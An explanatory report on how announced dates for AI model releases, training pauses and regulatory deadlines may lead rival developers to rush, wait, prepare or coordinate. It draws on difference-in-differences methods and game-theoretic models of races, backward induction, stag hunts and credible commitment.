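# Whether announced deadlines for AI releases or pauses change the behaviour of actors who expect them

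## Announced deadlines and the actors who expect them

An announced deadline is a publicly stated date on which an actor says it will start, stop, release or withdraw something. For example, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) might say on 1 March that it will stop training new models on 1 June. Nothing stops for three months, but its rivals now know the date and must decide what to do until then. Three months matters because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

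Governments, armies and shops often announce deadlines, and most of the evidence on how people behave before a deadline comes from them, with little from AI.

Actors may change their behaviour between the announcement of a deadline and the deadline itself because of what they expect to happen on that date. This is called an anticipation effect. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) describes forward-looking people or firms that react to the possibility of a new policy. Similarly, when a developer announces on 1 March that it will stop on 1 June, nobody knows yet whether it will. The announcement's credibility is the probability its audience assigns to the developer doing what it said on time.

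Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, name three things that make anticipation plausible: people look ahead, they have information about what is coming, and they gain something by acting early. They write the idea as an equation:

$$y_t = \lambda_0 d_t + \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \lambda_j E_t[d_{t+j}] + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is behaviour today, such as a rival's monthly spending on training. The term $d_t$ equals 1 if the restriction applies today and 0 if it does not, $E_t[d_{t+j}]$ is what people now expect it to be $j$ periods ahead, and $e_t$ is everything else. Each $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly a restriction expected $j$ periods from now affects behaviour today. Since $d$ can only be 0 or 1, the expectation is a probability, and once somebody has announced a date, that probability is the date's credibility. An announcement works only by changing the expectation,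 which stays the same if nobody believes the developer or if everybody had already guessed the date.

### Dates, conditions and the two ends of a restriction

The promise to stop on 1 June is a date-based commitment, a promise to act on a fixed calendar date whatever the circumstances. A condition-based commitment is a promise to act once something specified has happened, such as a model becoming able to do a certain dangerous thing. Rivals know how long they have until 1 June, but they have to guess when a condition will be met, and the company that made the promise often decides whether it has been.

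Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules published in 2023, included a deadline that was not tied to a calendar date. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released a model, Claude Opus 4, under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had broken the promise, because the policy then in force lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original wording required. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that the current policy does give capability thresholds for level 4. A calendar date would have left little room to dispute whether the deadline had arrived, though the two sides could still have disagreed about whether the promise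 stood. However, a fixed date does not adjust to how dangerous the models have become.

Some proposals combine timing with a capability threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legal "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. Under this proposal, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a large gain in capability would trigger a wait of some 60 to 90 days before the developer could use the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.

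The effect of a date also depends on whether it marks the start or the end of a restriction. A start date gives people a reason to act before the restriction begins, while an end date gives them a reason to wait until it is over. The developer in the example has announced only a start date, so its rivals know when it will pause but not when it will resume. If it had announced a pause from 1 June to 1 September, a customer might wait for its next model, and a rival would know that it had only three months without competition from the developer.

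### Five ways to respond

People who expect a date can do broadly five things about it.

- Rushing: doing more of an activity before a date after which a restriction applies. Drivers fill their tanks the night before a fuel tax goes up.
- Waiting out: holding back until an opponent's or rival's announced departure or pause has taken effect. An employee whose manager opposes her transfer keeps the request in a drawer until the manager's retirement party.
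- Preparing: getting ready for the situation after the date. A café on a road that the council will close in May starts a delivery service in April.
- Coordinating: using the date as a common point around which several actors arrange their own plans. The shops in a street all begin their winter sales on the day that the largest of them has advertised.
- Ignoring: carrying on as before. Commuters walk past a poster that promises a new tram line by spring, because the last two posters were wrong.

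Which response makes sense depends largely on whom the restriction binds. The developer that will stop on 1 June has a motive to rush, to fit extra training into April and May. Its rivals are under no restriction, so they have a motive to rush only if they expect a government or public pressure to make them stop too. Otherwise, a rival might delay an expensive launch until the summer, when the developer won't be able to respond with a better model. Critics of NATO's timetable for handing over security to Afghan forces similarly worried that the Taliban would wait until NATO's role ended. A rival might also prepare by lining up computing power and courting the developer's customers, or coordinate by announcing that it will stop on 1 June too, which is presumably what the developer hopes for.

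It is hard to tell from outside whether a rival that buys more chips before an announced deadline is rushing or preparing. If one rival speeds up while another holds back, the industry average may not change, and an observer who looks only at the average will conclude that everyone ignored the deadline.

### The dates that people expect in AI

Release dates are the most familiar kind of announced deadline. When a developer announces when a model will go on sale, customers decide whether to sign up for the current model or wait, investors adjust their revenue estimates, and rivals consider launching earlier.

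The start and end dates of a pause matter most to rivals and to the staff whose projects stop. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI gave details of a two-week training pause in August 2026. Outsiders can act early on a pause only if they hear of it in time, so a pause that a company describes only after it ends sets no deadline for anyone to expect.

Legislatures and regulators set legal compliance dates, from which companies must, for example, assess risks or admit auditors. Companies expect these dates, as do their customers, who may want proof of compliance well before the law requires it, and the officials who have to be ready to enforce the rule. Export-control dates are narrower. They set the day from which a seller needs a licence to ship certain chips to certain countries, or cannot ship them at all. Buyers in those countries have a very clear motive to rush purchases before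 that day, and sellers who are about to lose those buyers have the same motive to rush sales. The buyers' governments have reason to prepare by finding or building another source of supply.

A company may also announce a target date for a capability, such as a year by which it says it will have a system able to do a scientist's job. Such a date restricts nobody, so there is no need to rush to act before a restriction takes effect. Investors may still commit money because of the date, and staff may plan their careers around it. A government may take it as a warning, and a rival may see it as a boast or as a date to beat.

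### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose a developer announces a deadline and its rivals' spending on training rises by a third between March and June. To tell whether the announcement caused the rise, researchers would need to know how much the rivals would have spent without it. Economists call this the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

Plans also get out before the official announcement. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run to January 2027 made headlines on 30 November 2026, but the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. A before-and-after comparison based on the headline date would wrongly count five weeks of possible reactions as behaviour from before the news.

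The worst difficulty is that the conditions that lead a developer to announce a deadline can also change how its rivals behave. A developer is more likely to announce a pause when models are improving alarmingly fast, but that progress gives its rivals strong reason to spend more on training even without an announcement. When spending then rises, people attribute the increase to the announcement, although rapid progress contributed to both.

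Malani and Reif studied American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a wrongdoer. The caps lowered doctors' risk from patients' lawsuits, and the number of doctors in those states rose well before the caps became law. Newspapers had discussed the reforms years ahead, so doctors who expected a cap could sensibly have moved early. The usual explanation would instead be that the states passed caps in response to the change in the supply of doctors, or for reasons connected with it. Malani and Reif do not claim to know which explanation is right, and they offer no test that cleanly separates the two.

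The estimated effect of the caps on the supply of doctors depends on whether the early rise is treated as anticipation. If anticipation is ignored, the estimate is an increase of 1.1 per cent. Counting the early rise as anticipation gives an increase of 1.5 to 2.6 per cent after adoption, with a further effect of 0.9 to 1.9 per cent in each of the two years before. The first estimate is lower because its "before" period already includes doctors who had reacted to the expected caps.

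### Comparing the affected with the unaffected

The standard tool for such problems is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much a group affected by the event changed from before it to after it, then subtracts the change in an unaffected group over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as a boom or a general fashion. The method assumes that, without the event, the two groups would on average have changed by the same amount. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) call this assumption parallel trends in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*.

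*Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) uses divorce to show how an average effect can hide changes over time. From 1969 many American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, and the national divorce rate rose from around three per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to over five by 1980. Divorce also rose in the states that kept their old laws, and the simple comparison gives an effect of −0.22 per thousand with a standard error of 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the states are followed year by year, the laws seem to have raised divorce by about 0.3 per thousand for seven years, after which the rate fell to roughly 0.4 below where it would otherwise have been, perhaps because the couples who had been waiting to part had by then done so.

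An announced deadline involves two events, the announcement and the action planned for that date. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, distinguish the plan to implement a policy from its implementation. They cite evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The insurers must have been reacting to the plan. By the same logic, a restriction that is announced and later abandoned is especially useful to researchers, because the restriction itself cannot have affected behaviour.

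An invented example shows why the separation matters. In March, a government announces that from June firms in country A, but not country B, will need a licence to buy a certain chip.

| Chips bought per month | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 150 | 20 |
| Country B | 80 | 90 | 90 |

From February to May, purchases rise by 50 in A and by 10 in B, so the announcement accounts for a rush of 40 extra chips a month. Purchases in A then fall by 130 while those in B stay level, so a researcher who uses May as the "before" month would see the licence rule as having cut purchases by 130. Measured from February, relative to B, the cut is 90, and the other 40 is the end of the rush. Buyers first moved in the opposite direction to the one the rule would push them, so their early reaction makes the rule's effect look too big, whereas the doctors' early reaction made the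 later effect look too small.

The remedy is to move the baseline back to a time before anyone could react, as *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) does for policies that governments announce in advance. This works only if the researcher knows when people began to react, so leaks are again a problem.

Researchers also cannot take parallel trends for granted. The expansion of Medicaid is a textbook example of the method, but *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) finds that the gap between states that expanded in 2014 and those that never did was already drifting upwards before then, and a formal test decisively rejects parallel trends. Finding no such drift is only mildly reassuring, since Roth and colleagues point out that these tests often lack the statistical power to detect one.

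The method is harder to apply to frontier AI than to divorce law. There are few frontier developers, and Abadie and colleagues warn that even comparing California with New York is likely to mislead, because chance events in either state can outweigh the effect of a law. The standard method also assumes that what happens to one member of the study does not affect the others, but a developer's pause is of interest because of its effect on competitors. Every competitor also reads the same announcement on the same day. Malani and Reif describe an equivalent case in which doctors in two states expect a cap and react to it, but only one state adopts it. The two states' trends stay parallel until the adoption, so a researcher comparing them would see no anticipation.

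## What theory predicts before an expected date

Economists and game theorists have modelled how people who think ahead would behave before a date they expect. In some models people rush, in others they wait, and in others the date helps them act together when nobody would act alone. The predictions can differ without any of them being wrong, because the models make different assumptions about what people want, what they know and whom the date restricts.

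### Rushing before a pause

The simplest case has one developer. Suppose a government announces on 1 March that all training of frontier models must stop on 1 June for six months. The developer thinks the pause will happen with probability $p$. Before 1 June, it can make $x$ extra months of progress, for example by renting more chips and cancelling leave. Each extra month is worth $b$ more to the developer if the pause happens, since it can't do the same work during the pause. The extra effort costs $cx^2/2$, so a second extra month costs three times as much as the first. This example uses invented numbers and doesn't estimate how any real company would behave.

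The developer chooses $x$ to make its expected gain, minus the cost, as large as possible:

$$p\,b\,x - \frac{c\,x^2}{2}$$

As progress $x$ increases, the expected gain rises at the rate $pb$ and the cost rises at the rate $cx$. The developer keeps going until the two rates are equal, which gives $x^* = pb/c$. With $b/c = 3$, this becomes $x^* = 3p$.

| Credibility of the pause | Extra progress before June | If the government keeps the pause | If the government drops it |
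|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 months | 3.3 months slower | 2.7 months faster |
| 0.2 | 0.6 months | 5.4 months slower | 0.6 months faster |

A government that wants delay does worst when the developer believes in the pause and the government then drops it. The developer has already rushed, and no six-month halt follows to offset the 2.7 months it gained. This can happen even if the government was sincere, because it may intend the halt in March but no longer want it in June, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

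The delay is longest when a developer doubts an announced pause and the government carries it out anyway. A government could not rely on this for long, because companies that had seen it carry out one pause would believe it the next time.

If the developer judges the odds correctly, the announcement still slows progress on average. At a probability of 0.9, nine announced pauses in ten delay progress by 3.3 months and the tenth speeds it up by 2.7, so the average delay is 2.7 months. In general the average delay is $p(L - b/c)$, where $L$ is the length of the pause. If $b$ stayed the same, announcing a pause of under three months would therefore speed up development on average, but $b$ would probably be smaller, since a short pause gives less reason to rush.

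The formula doesn't limit how much compute the developer can use. Gaining 2.7 extra months of progress with three months' notice means working at almost double the normal pace, and the developer may not be able to get enough chips. If it could gain only one extra month, a pause it expected would delay progress by five months if the pause went ahead, or speed progress up by one month if the pause was dropped.

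The table also leaves out preparation. A developer that spends the spring and summer building data centres may make up some of the lost time after the pause, so the delay may be shorter than the table shows. The table also covers only one developer. Several developers might each rush because the others were rushing, or they might all agree not to.

### Waiting until a rival has paused

The incentives change when the date restricts somebody else. Suppose the leading developer announces that it alone will pause from 1 June to 1 September, and a rival has a new model ready in March. The rival earns 4 a month if it launches at once, because the leader releases a better model in response, and 10 a month if it launches during the pause, when the leader can't respond.

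A rival that launches in March gets 4 a month for six months, or 24 by the end of August. If it waits, it gets nothing for the first three months. It then gets 10 a month for three months, or 30, if the leader pauses, but only 12 in total if the leader doesn't. If the rival thinks the pause has probability $p$, waiting is worth an expected $12 + 18p$, which is more than 24 only if $p$ is above two-thirds.

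Longer notice discourages waiting. If the leader had announced its pause six months ahead, the rival would have earned 36 by launching immediately, more than it could have earned by waiting, even if the pause were certain to happen.

Actors may also wait in order to influence their opponent, as in models of insurgency where rebels lie low to look weak so that foreign troops will leave.

### How a known last day undoes cooperation

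A date can also mark the end of a relationship. Two developers might agree to warn each other every month, until 1 June, about dangerous behaviour in their models. They would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by withholding its warnings, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both give warnings than if neither does.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), each player gets a payoff of 1 for a round in which both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who defects against a cooperator gets more than 1, say 1.5, and the cooperator loses something, say 1. If the rounds went on indefinitely, the fear of losing the other's cooperation in later rounds could keep both players cooperating.

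When the last round is known, that fear disappears. In May, the last month of the arrangement, neither developer has future cooperation to lose, so both withhold their warnings. In April both know that cooperation will fail in May whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate in April either. The same reasoning applies to March, and it would apply to every month of a hundred-month arrangement. This is backward induction, reasoning from the last period of an interaction to the first, which Luce and Raiffa applied to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Games and Decisions* (1957).

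*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells a story about shops in which the economist Reinhard Selten found the same logic in 1978. A chain has a branch in each of twenty towns, and in one town after another a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. The chain earns 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where they share the market peacefully, and 0 where the chain starts a price war. A competitor is better off staying out than facing a price war. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. The twentieth competitor knows this and will open a shop, which makes a price war in the nineteenth town pointless, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All twenty competitors therefore open shops and the chain earns 40, although common sense suggests that it should fight the first few to frighten off the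 rest.

Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible than his own proof. Trockel gives some idea why. If the chain fought the first seven competitors and the next nine then stayed out, it would earn 45, even if it earned nothing in the last four towns. A regulator whose powers expire on a known date is in a similar position, since the companies it threatens can count its remaining cases.

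### Doubts that restore cooperation, and doubts that destroy it

Kreps and colleagues found the unravelling result "disturbing" because players in a very large number of experiments had cooperated for at least part of the game. To explain this cooperation, they assumed that one player is slightly unsure what kind of player the other is. The other is an ordinary, selfish player, but the first thinks there is a slight chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying whatever the opponent did in the previous round.

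If the selfish player defects after his opponent has cooperated, he gives himself away, and from then on neither cooperates. If he imitates tit-for-tat, his opponent still has a reason to cooperate, and he collects 1 a round for as long as that lasts. With many rounds to go, this is worth more than a single 1.5. Both players therefore cooperate until the end is fairly close. Let $\delta$ be the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player, $g$ the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and $\ell$ the cooperator's loss. Leaving aside equilibria that another would improve on, nobody defects while more than this number of rounds remain:

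$$1 + \frac{2g + 4\ell + 2\delta}{\delta}$$

The bound on the number of rounds with defection doesn't depend on the length of the game, so a longer game adds only cooperative rounds. But the bound can be large. With a payoff of 1.5, a loss of 1 and a 10 per cent chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it is 73 rounds, or six years of monthly warnings, so it doesn't guarantee any cooperation during a three-month countdown. Kreps and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. If the opponent were certain to play tit-for-tat, it would still allow defection in the last ten rounds, although defection would occur only in the last one.

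Cooperation can survive even when both players know that neither plays tit-for-tat, as long as one of them isn't sure that the other knows this. Each then acts as if the other might play tit-for-tat, because he gains by doing so. But cooperation still unravels if one player is unsure only about what the other gains from a single round and has no private information of his own.

A little uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. An agreement to exchange warnings "until about the summer" might therefore hold up better than one that expires at midnight on 31 May. Experimenters have since tested how quickly cooperation breaks down among real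 players.

Backward induction can also help rivals to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At some point the risk outweighs the profit from going further, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes beyond it. Because both firms move at a fixed speed, this point is both a level of capability and a date.

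The argument assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other does. If there is a delay, each prefers to stop second, once it is sure the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A shared date, such as 1 June, is meant to remove the temptation to go second, but a firm can still wait until 2 June to see whether the other has stopped.

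Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster, even if both are sensible and would otherwise have stopped together. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, slight doubt makes cooperation possible because the players suspect each other of being nicer than they are, whereas rivals in AI tend to suspect each other of being worse than they are.

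### A date as a meeting point

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't talk to each other may still make the same choice because it stands out, making it a focal point. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without arranging it beforehand, many named Grand Central Station and nearly all named noon. Noon's only advantage over ten past eleven is that each person expects the other to think of it. An announced date can also be a focal point for several developers who would each stop if the others did, because it gives them a common time to stop.

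Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version in which two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. Either can instead catch a hare alone and be sure of 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. A hunter should go for the stag only if he thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same.

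Coordination in a stag hunt becomes harder as the number of players who must cooperate grows. If five developers must all stop, and each thinks every other is 90 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all four others stop is only about 66 per cent, and continuing development is the better choice. This calculation assumes that the four decisions are independent. A prominent public date can make them less independent, because it gives every developer the same reason to expect the others to stop.

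Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, help to show when a date could have this effect. Here two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The outcome depends on a single measure of the danger, the effective hazard:

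- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint at the pace of safety research is not.
- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both are equilibria.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

In one of their numerical examples, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The firms could then either race or hold back, and a public date might move them from racing to restraint. If the hazard were 0.3, each firm would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown, so choosing a memorable date for it wouldn't help.

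The example also suggests why it is hard to persuade one firm to pause temporarily. A slightly more advanced firm could slow down until its rival catches up and then resume racing. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit this way, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is small, about 1.5 per cent, but the leader gets only a short period of safety in return. If the rival would respond by holding back permanently, the leader would earn more by slowing down than by racing.

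Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that stops releasing models on 1 June may keep training them in private, and the longer this goes undetected, the bigger the lead it can build. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some levels of risk, joint restraint breaks down if detection takes longer than a certain time.

### Deadlines that get shared work done

Cooperation can unravel before a known last day when each side gains at the other's expense, but a deadline can increase cooperation when people are working towards something they all want. Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, study teams whose members can't see how hard the others work, on a project that may take an unknown time or never succeed. Each member leaves some of the work to the others and puts off their own, with longer delays in larger teams. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

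An invented example shows why. Two developers are designing a safety test that would be worth 10 to each of them. A month's work by either costs it 3 and has a 40 per cent chance of finishing the test. In the last month, working has an expected value of 4, so it is worthwhile even if the other developer does nothing. But if one more month remains and the partner will work then, a developer that does nothing now still has a 40 per cent chance of getting the 10 later, which is worth 4. Finishing now would therefore add only 6, and a 40 per cent chance of 6 is worth 2.4, less than the cost of working. The developer does better to wait, and its partner may wait too.

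A deadline can be too far away or too close, according to *Delay and deadlines* (2014). When it is far off, partners who haven't yet succeeded rely on each other's efforts. When it is close, partners who have succeeded hide their success so that the others keep working. In AI safety, that could be harmful if a developer withheld a working test for a month.

### A race without a date

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), has no dates in it. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$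 if a rival's does, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also costs the team $\varepsilon/n$, because it would have won anyway one time in $n$ and its AI is now more dangerous. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

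$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A wide range of capabilities makes it safer, because corner-cutting is then less likely to change who wins. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
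|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that halving the enmity between five teams with no information about capabilities cuts the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. More surprisingly, it finds that giving the teams information can raise the risk, which seems to conflict with the case for openness in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. However, the two models involve different kinds of information. The teams in the first learn how close their competitors are but can't agree to slow down in response, whereas the firms in the second can reward each other's restraint.

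Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a common stopping date, but their model can be extended to include one. If every team stops on 1 June and later resumes from where it left off, the gaps between them don't change. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, $e$. With $e = 1$, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If only the leader paused and its lead shrank to 0.2, the risk would rise to 80 per cent, so on these assumptions a common pause is safer than a pause by the leader alone.

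A date after which nobody may ever finish works differently. Ignoring rivals for now, suppose a team has a capability of 1.2 and values a world without powerful AI at 0.4, and that it can finish in time only if its capability minus its safety reaches some minimum, which is higher for earlier dates.

If the minimum is 0.2, the team can finish with full safety, and the date changes nothing. If it is 0.7, the team must cut its safety to 0.5, and it will, because an even chance of success is worth more to it than 0.4. If the minimum is 1, the team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, so it gives up. The danger is greatest at the earliest date that doesn't make the team give up. Here that means a minimum just under 0.8, where the chance of disaster is almost 60 per cent.

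People may also cut corners on safety without expecting a particular date. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger immediate rewards, but added to a private risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices partly to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just to appetite for risk.

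### What decides between rushing, waiting and coordinating

Much depends on whether a developer would still want to race if it knew that its rivals had stopped. If so, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and it learns from a common date only when its rivals will be paused. If it would rather stop too, it is in a stag hunt.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common assumption that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overrate the prize and underrate the dangers, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Some AI company leaders have also described preferences that fit a stag hunt, in which each side would rather cooperate if the others do. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Dario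 Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both could say this without committing their companies to act.

The difference also affects whether anybody can go first. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever helps first can expect nothing in return, and both lose their harvests. In a stag hunt, the second hunter would follow the first. If developers were in that position, one could stop publicly and the others would join it. They would have little need for a date, unless the first to stop would lose too much or nobody could check that it had stopped.

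Rushing before a date is likely to take less confidence in it than waiting or stopping together, because a developer can rush a little or a lot but must either launch a model or hold it back. In the worked examples, which use invented payoffs, a developer that gives its own pause a 50 per cent chance fits in 1.5 extra months of work beforehand. A rival that gives the leader's pause the same chance doesn't wait for it, since it would need to be two-thirds sure, and a hunter with the same doubts about his partner goes after the hare. A date that people only half believe could therefore cause a rush without any restraint to offset it.

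## When an announced date is believed

A developer that wants its rivals to wait, or to stop alongside it, has to convince them that it will keep to its date even if it no longer wants to by then.

### Promises worth making and worth breaking

Suppose the developer announces on 1 March that it will stop training on 1 June, and in return a rival that favours a pause offers to share its safety research in April and May. The developer would gain 5 from the research and lose 3 by stopping, so the exchange would leave it 2 better off. But by 1 June it already has the research and would only lose 3 by stopping, so it keeps training. If the rival foresees this, it shares nothing, and the developer gets 0 instead of 2.

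In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that this problem, time inconsistency, can affect even a government that has good aims, understands the economy and looks far ahead. Their example is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It could keep them away by refusing to build dams and levees there. But once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better policy. People know this, so they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

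Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's actions in two periods, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each, and $S$ the benefit to society. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends on $\pi_2$ as well as on $\pi_1$. The functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how people respond. The best plan chooses $\pi_2$ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

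The first term is the effect of levees on what people do next, and the second is the direct benefit of the levees minus their cost. The third is the effect of expected levees on the earlier decision to build houses, multiplied by what that decision is worth to society. By the second period, the houses are already built, so the government ignores the third term and builds the levees.

Patents create the same temptation. Once a drug exists, society would gain if every firm could copy it immediately, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would seriously propose abolishing patents on existing inventions. Governments instead choose a general rule for how long patents last.

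### Ways to make a promise hold

Tingley (2011) notes that most bargaining models assume a promise has little influence if there is no penalty for breaking it. In the example, breaking the promise leaves the developer better off by 3, so its rival can rely on the promise only if the developer cannot break it or would face a penalty greater than 3.

Thomas Schelling used the game of chicken to illustrate how someone can make it impossible to change their mind. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver must. A developer could do something similar by leasing its chips to a university from June to August under a contract it can't cancel. It could still rent other chips, so the contract would make changing its mind expensive but not impossible.

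*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words believable. They can sink costs by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking.

Money that the developer spends in March can help only by showing what it intends, because the money is gone whether or not it stops in June and so doesn't change its incentive to continue. In the example, the spending is a poor signal. A developer that plans to cheat gains 5 if its rival believes it, while one that plans to stop gains only 2, so the cheat would spend more to look sincere. A better signal would cost the cheat more than the sincere developer. Turning away customers who want a model trained in July would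 do that, because a developer that means to pause can't serve them anyway.

Some actions combine the two kinds of cost. Mobilising troops, for example, costs a government money whatever happens, but it also improves the government's chances in a war and so makes it more willing to fight. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) includes both effects in one model and finds that bluffing is possible, which it isn't in models with only one of them.

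Reputation also commits a developer to its announced date if the developer expects to need its rivals' trust again and that trust is worth more than 3. This commitment is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a developer that thinks the next six months will decide who leads the industry has little reason to protect its reputation for later. Similarly, the chain store in Selten's model has no reason to fight a new competitor in the last town.

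A company can also change a voluntary promise before it falls due, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it removed the pledge to pause from its safety policy. A legal requirement is harder for the company to change, because somebody else sets the rule and the penalty. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem there even if nobody believed the government would refuse to build levees. But governments can postpone their own deadlines, as the United States has repeatedly done with those for tariffs and the sale of TikTok.

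The other penalties for breaking a promise depend on outside verification, which adds no penalty of its own. If the developer loses 5 when outsiders find out, and they find out half the time, its expected loss is 2.5. Breaking the promise saves it 3, so the developer breaks it. With inspectors who would catch it four times in five, the expected loss rises to 4 and the developer keeps the promise.

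### Whether audiences punish a broken word

The penalty that political scientists have studied most is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs give democracies an advantage in international crises, because their opponents know that voters will punish a bluff.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for such punishment in crises since 1945 and found hardly any, although they picked cases that should have suited the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum. They give four reasons:

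- Leaders avoid committing themselves. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that created a commitment the leader didn't already have, and most warnings left the time and the nature of the response open.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what their leader said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to use it.
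- Voters care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat.
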